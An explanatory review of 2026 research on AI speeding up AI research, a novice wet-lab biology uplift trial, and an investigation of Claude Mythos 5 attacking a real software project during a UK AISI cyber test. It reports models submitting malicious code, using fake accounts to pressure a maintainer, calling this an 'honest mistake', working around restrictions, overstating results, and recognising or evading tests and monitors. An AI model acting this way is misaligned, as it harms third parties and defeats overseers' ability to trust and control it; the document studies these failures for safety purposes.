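METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released about four months later. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

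That is a large gain between two models released so close together, although it comes from a single task. The task suits AI, because a computer can measure a program's running time automatically and an agent can try one change after another. The experiment compares one model with another, so it can't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. To measure that, METR would need a chain of such comparisons leading back to a model old enough that people would still agree to work without it.

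### Giving an agent the whole research question

In all these experiments a person is in charge. Two studies from 2026 tested how well agents do research by themselves.

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Owen concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that it cannot. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent one themselves.

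In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about personas, and the other was about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit, and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

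The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, found nothing, and presented this as a substantial negative result. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

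Feedback didn't help the agents much. They had instructions to get AI reviews of their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The AI reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

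Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind peer review avoids those biases, and AI-written papers have sometimes passed it. One of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But peer review is noisy. In two experiments, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. The reviewers in the Kirgis study had spent months on the same questions, which makes their rejections more informative than a single acceptance elsewhere.

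### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement between measurements of how far AI can do AI research arises because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides its own measurements into inputs, such as how much staff use agents; the research process; and outputs, such as experiments and scores on a capability index. A big change in one need not produce a big change in the next. AI can therefore make a company's engineers eight times as productive by one measure, yet only double the company's rate of progress and still fail to produce a publishable paper.

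Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four to write code, three to run experiments on a limited supply of chips, and three to decide what to try and what the results mean. If AI wrote all the code ten times as fast, coding would take 0.4 weeks and the whole project 6.4, so the project would go about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take six weeks.

Suppose also that half of AI progress used to come from research like this and half from larger training runs, which keep growing at their old rate. The overall rate of progress is then 0.5 × 1.56 + 0.5, or about 1.3 times what it was.

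| What the company measures | Result in this example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 100% |
| Speed of coding | 10 times as fast |
| Speed of a research project | 1.6 times as fast |
| Rate of AI progress | 1.3 times as fast |

A company in this position could truthfully announce any of the four. The example is too simple in some ways, since researchers who save time on code may start more projects or choose experiments that need more code and fewer chips. But it explains how AI could write all of a company's code yet raise its rate of progress by only about 30%. It also shows why it is useful to know which parts of the work AI can't yet do. Epoch AI has made a first attempt to identify them by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and using its own judgement to rate, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one.

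Cotra does the calculation in reverse, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, though she did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. As Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a doubling of overall progress requires a much bigger speed-up for the researchers themselves. If research and larger training runs each contributed half of past progress, and only research has sped up, then research must go three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Research in turn needs both human work and computing power for experiments, and she assumes that they matter equally:

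speed of research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the labour estimate to roughly ten times. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, but METR had found this kind of self-report unreliable in May, so its closeness to Cotra's figure adds only a little support.

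A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the findings of Owen and of Kirgis and colleagues. The ten-week project includes seven weeks of human work, three of them spent on judgement. If AI did the coding instantly but didn't help with judgement, people would work only 7/3, or about 2.3, times as fast. For a tenfold gain, AI must also speed up judgement, or judgement must take up less than a tenth of researchers' time. The difference could arise because Anthropic's staff use newer models than those two studies did, or because a person can benefit greatly from an agent that couldn't manage a project alone. If neither explains it, the most likely explanation is that progress has not doubled, or that AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

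How far AI can do AI research matters for forecasts because progress could compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better ones. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Many people revised their forecasts after METR's assessment, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of these revisions and the views of many sceptics. Whether progress compounds depends on bottlenecks such as computing power for experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

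### AI doing safety research

The same automation could help safety researchers keep up. Agents have already worked on at least one alignment problem with a measurable score, which is how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen and colleagues had several agents work on the problem in parallel. Kirgis and colleagues list the experiment among those in which agents have beaten human experts, though the comparison with people was limited.

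Researchers commonly score this kind of work by how much of the gap between the two models a training method closes:

share of gap closed = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's score, c is the score of the strong model when it trains on correct answers, and s is its score when it trains on the weak model's answers. If w is 60%, c is 90% and s is 75%, the method has closed half of the gap between w and c. An agent can propose a method, train the model, read the score and try again, hundreds of times if necessary.

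The score can be calculated only because the researchers already have the correct answers. In the situation the experiment imitates, people would be supervising work they couldn't check, so nobody could calculate c or s. A method that scores well might also exploit some peculiarity of the test and fail elsewhere. People therefore still have to judge whether a high-scoring method would work where no score is available.

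Many safety questions have no such score. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is hiding its misbehaviour has to decide what would count as evidence and when a negative result is convincing. The agents in the Kirgis study did worst at these judgements. They tended to present weak negative results as findings, which would be particularly harmful in safety research, where failing to find a problem can be a reason to release a model.

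Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may accelerate safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, and a model that conceals its misbehaviour can make safety seem to have improved. They recommend that companies track the two separately, starting with the easiest methods, evaluations and staff surveys. Randomised trials could also compare them but would take much more effort. METR's public estimate for Anthropic covers only capabilities, so it can't show whether the company's safety research has sped up by a similar amount.

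## A randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology

METR's trials with software developers were uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Researchers also use uplift studies to assess the risk of misuse. In one common threat model, a person with little training uses a language model to make a biological weapon. A written test can show that the model solves laboratory problems correctly, but not whether a beginner would ask it the right questions, notice its mistakes, or have the manual skill to follow its advice.

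By early 2025, developers could no longer take much reassurance from written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). Most public uplift studies up to then had also been done on paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one from Anthropic, in which two groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, but did not have to carry out any part of it. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

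Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before assignment, and then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025.

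The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Staff taught the participants laboratory safety but no biology. For each task, participants received a goal and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

Hong and colleagues named the trial's main test, or primary outcome, in advance. It was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. A trial with many outcomes will usually produce a few that favour AI by chance, and naming the primary outcome in advance keeps researchers from presenting one of those as the finding. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

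| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

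The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, in two sets of participants, and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is weak evidence.

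Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely count the same people repeatedly. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

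In the trial, mid-2025 AI models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory procedures, though the models may have given a modest benefit.

### How to read a null result

A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that there is none, because it may have been too small to detect one. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and it depends heavily on how many participants succeed.

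Suppose a trial has 76 people in each arm, 5% of people succeed unaided, and AI doubles this to 10%. The researchers should expect about four successes without AI and eight with it, but a gap of four people often arises by chance. If four people succeeded without AI, about twelve would have to succeed with it for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. A trial of this size would therefore detect the doubling only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would need about 435 people in each arm.

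From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people in each arm would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than expected. For example, the researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed in assembling DNA, and only 18.4% did. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These chances are somewhat better than in the illustration, partly because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI.

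The p-value for the primary outcome was 0.76, which means that if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. People often misread this p-value as a 76% probability that AI has no effect.

The confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

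The result is more informative in percentage points. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Before the results came out, biology experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) had expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. The trial is good evidence against a gain that large, but it can't rule out that AI makes success 2.25 times as likely, which the forecast also implied.

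Both measures matter for the threat model. If AI doubles the success rate, twice as many of the people who try will succeed, however low the rate was to begin with. But if only a few novices in a hundred can complete even these simplified tasks, in a laboratory already built and stocked for them, the danger from novices is smaller than the experts had assumed, with or without AI.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts. It's unclear how much the trial caused this, since people often move towards the group when they learn what others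 think. The same respondents predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

### Why high test scores didn't become laboratory success

AI does help novices a great deal with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on written and coding problems. Novices answered about 5% of the problems correctly without AI and over 17% with it, and those with AI sometimes matched or beat human experts. The two groups did about equally well on only one test, which covered long-form virology questions.

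Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the contrast with their own result. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models also often recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no better at requesting the correct ones.

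The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. If poor use were the main obstacle, however, participants who used AI more should have done better. In the cell task, Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded, though the estimate was imprecise.

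Much laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Better models might not make these skills easier to convey, but they could well stop recommending the wrong materials.

### Newer models and more skilled users

The trial's results for the AI group are already out of date, because most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out and developers have released several generations of models since. The results for the internet group will stay useful for longer, because they give later researchers a baseline that experts used to disagree about. No public laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested the models of late 2026.

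The trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. Its cost of $1.9 million was less of an obstacle than the time it took, since Righetti estimates that one well-known set of written biology tests cost $2.9 million. Righetti proposes running such a trial about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests, which companies can repeat for every model, still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

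This would work only where a company can reverse its decision. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded.

The trial also tested only novices. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Trained scientists can spot errors that a novice would miss, and they already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, so a null result for novices is weak evidence about them. Trials with experts would be harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and it's difficult to define success when the task is to invent something new rather than follow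 an established procedure.

The trial may overestimate or underestimate the danger from novices. Real attackers would have to find a laboratory and obtain materials, which Active Site provided, and then combine the separate steps into one project. But they could also work longer than eight weeks, get help from other people and use software built for biology.

### How a developer decides in the meantime

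Companies release models every few months, so they have to judge biological risk without an up-to-date trial. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is mainly relevant to CB-1, and Anthropic adds safeguards without waiting for such a trial to find an effect. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This is consistent with the trial's results, because the trial had little chance of detecting a modest uplift and tested much weaker models. Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to develop and companies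 need experience to reduce false alarms.

No comparable trial supports the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, its wording before the May revision focused on whether a model assisted "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The revised wording concerns replacing a world-leading specialist, which sounds like a higher bar than assisting a team that already has experts, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

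Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below it. This kind of comparison is quick and often reasonable, but small improvements can add up to a large change over several models, so Anthropic also needs tests of absolute capability.

Anthropic relies heavily on exercises with experts to judge whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR discusses this dependence in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, and knows of no automated CB-2 test that Anthropic has introduced since May. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. The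 graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

In the scenario about viruses, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the other scenario. The trial with novices gives a reason to treat such opinions carefully. Over its eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Comparing the participants with a control group of experts working without the model would measure the model's effect, although with 16 people in a scenario the comparison could detect only a very large one.

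Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a step change. The scores rise a little with each model, and Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now limit the models. If the participants in an exercise hadn't found it, their score would still be reassuring. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to state what score would have put the model over the threshold. Hong and colleagues named their main outcome before the trial began, and a company could do the same with its threshold, so that it doesn't decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score.

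## Investigating why a model attacked a real software project during a test

Uplift studies concern harm that a person intends and a model makes easier. A model working as an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, and tests of its ability don't show how likely that is. In July 2026, a capability evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, produced unplanned evidence about this propensity. Claude Mythos 5 had to solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. When it got stuck, it attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise.

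According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, staff gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public can't use the models in this form.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes first. It then concluded that the target network used software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and picked a public project there without properly checking whether it was connected to the target. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used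 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained attack, so they aren't independent events.

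UK AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it wasn't watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also put the intended solution off limits. An impossible task might well push an agent towards extreme measures, but some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the incident with others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He thinks the incidents had different causes but shared one failure, a lack of monitoring.

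### Replaying the attack with different facts

The incident showed that Mythos 5 could behave this way, but not why. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the cause is worth finding because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. To look for the cause, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in simulation while changing what the model knew.

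A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent software periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas", which Mythos 5 had used for real people, and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise, that an attack would affect real people, and that it would not lead to the protected data. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nothing Mythos 5 did could affect a real person.

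The researchers ran each model 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16, for 225 runs per model. A run counted as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they put the model in the same situation and asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the maintainer was in scope.

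The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. With about four clarifications, most of its answers began to describe the attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. This is unlikely to be luck, because a model that attacked 80% of the time would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of attacking in every run.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the number of attacks fell to 3 out of 25. It's worrying that there were any at all, although a model might give more weight to the same instruction if it came from a user or developer.

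Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The replays also start in the middle of an attack, so every model began with Mythos 5's plan and a record of the hostile steps Mythos 5 had already taken. The results therefore show how readily a model continues an attack, which may be quite different from how readily it starts one.

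### Why Mythos 5 attacked

Mythos 5 often asserted in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the exercise, which suggests it was mistaken about the facts. But if it had drawn this conclusion from the evidence, the clarifications should have stopped it, and they made no difference. When Järviniemi and colleagues told several models to investigate whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was, although the other models usually did.

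Mythos 5 also became more convinced that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers questioned it after every turn in the 25 runs with all the clarifications, it said so more and more often. They had another model, Opus 5, review what Mythos 5 had seen during those turns. Opus 5 judged that the new information counted against a connection with the exercise in 18 runs, supported one in a single run, and made no difference in six.

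Another possibility is that Mythos 5 didn't consider the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This could explain many of the attacks, but not those in which a model wrote about the harm and attacked anyway. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a discussion it planned to interfere with, then decided that the situation was "presumably staged".

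Mythos 5 may instead have pursued the task regardless of the consequences. This would explain why facts about the maintainer made no difference to how often it attacked. But a plain instruction prevented most of the attacks, so Mythos 5 wasn't indifferent to the limits it was given. An agent focused only on getting the protected data should also have given up the attack once its summary stated that the attack wouldn't reach that data.

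Järviniemi and colleagues favour a combination of these, which they call "motivated reasoning". On this view, Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task, and its reasoning tended towards whatever conclusion would make its current approach acceptable. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. It had found the project by searching for words related to the exercise, and then treated the match as evidence of a connection. It sometimes cited the year, 2026, as a sign that the dates were invented.

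Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable models from Anthropic did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as a sign of bias, but it would be expected to some extent even without bias, because the maintainer was real and a model that concluded otherwise had only bad arguments to choose from. A clearer experiment would vary which answer lets the model finish its task and check whether the errors shift to favour that answer. Mythos 5's growing conviction during the attack is better evidence of bias, since most of what it learned suggested that the maintainer was real.

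Training could produce this pattern if it rewards models for finishing tasks regardless of how they reason. That would be close to reward seeking, in which a model acts to get a high score from whatever grades it. Järviniemi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

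If they are right, monitoring becomes harder, because a model whose reasoning has led it to treat an attack as legitimate may show no sign of wrongdoing in that reasoning. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents for this reason.

### Anthropic's findings

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as UK AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model had repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the evaluation. It also reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but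 that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This fits the UK AISI replays, in which the attack was already under way.

Anthropic had already investigated similar incidents of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude therefore had better reason than Mythos 5 had at UK AISI to believe that its targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

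On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, a Fortune article from the same month, describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Some of these actions happened while staff used Claude for ordinary work, so the tendency to work around restrictions isn't confined to tests.

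### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, but this time no attack had started. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in the model's reasoning when it did not.

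| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
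| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. GPT-5.5 also often continued the attack in the replays, where Mythos 5 had already done much of the work. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs reached the text-length limit before they were due to end.

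Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests improved training may be part of the reason. UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did this much more often.

Evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack more often than it would in reality because it considers the attack harmless, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. UK AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of the replays for the same reason. Astra's attacks still broke the rules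 of the exercise, whether or not anyone could have been hurt.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition could explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test. Then:

measured attack rate = (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of tests that the model recognises, and r is how often it attacks when it doesn't recognise one. Mythos 5.1's measured rate was 0.3%. If r were still 60%, the model would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to score that low. If r had fallen to 1%, recognising 70% would be enough. In the first case it would be about as dangerous as Mythos 5 in real use, and in the second it would be far safer, but its score would be the same.

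It would be hard for a model to recognise 99.5% of tests, so some of the improvement is probably real. The researchers can't confirm this from what the models write, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When they asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea itself in only 2% of runs.

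Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness in the model's internal computation. In 43% of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures from the company's system card and objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

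OpenAI has the same difficulty. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, and fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than from GPT-6 Astra. The model was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

### Making the tests more informative

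More realistic tests would give models fewer clues that they are being tested, and UK AISI is working on this. But the July evaluation was close to a real situation, and a real maintainer had to deal with the result. UK AISI has since restricted internet access in its cybersecurity exercises, which makes them safer but may also make them easier to recognise as tests. After an earlier study of whether models sabotage safety research, UK AISI warned that a sophisticated model might do so only when confident of success, so a realistic test also needs to offer an opportunity for sabotage that looks likely to succeed.

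Developers can also search transcripts of past model behaviour for further incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and evaluations. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. UK AISI has scanned around 40,000 of its own past test transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

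Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but they show only harm that has already happened, and researchers can't change one fact at a time as they can in a replay. Searches can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts did when it overlooked a batch that contained the fourth incident. A reviewing model might also accept another model's mistaken justification for an attack.

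Cheema wants developers to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. The easiest way is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. But the scenarios that make a model suspicious may differ in other ways, such as by offering an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving a model the same scenario with and without a clue that it is a test, although the model might recognise the version without the clue as a test too.

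For now, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real. This could make some models look more dangerous than they are. But Mythos 5 also said that a real person was not real. OpenAI checked its internal traffic, where the work was real, and found signs in 0.76% of it that models thought they were in a simulation.

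## Creating flawed models to learn how misbehaviour arises

The UK AISI researchers who replayed Mythos 5's attack suspected that its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks even when it reasoned badly. They couldn't check, because they had little information about how Anthropic had trained it. Testing such a suspicion requires control over the training. Some researchers therefore give a model a known flaw in order to study that flaw, much as biologists breed mice that develop a particular disease. They call the result a model organism.

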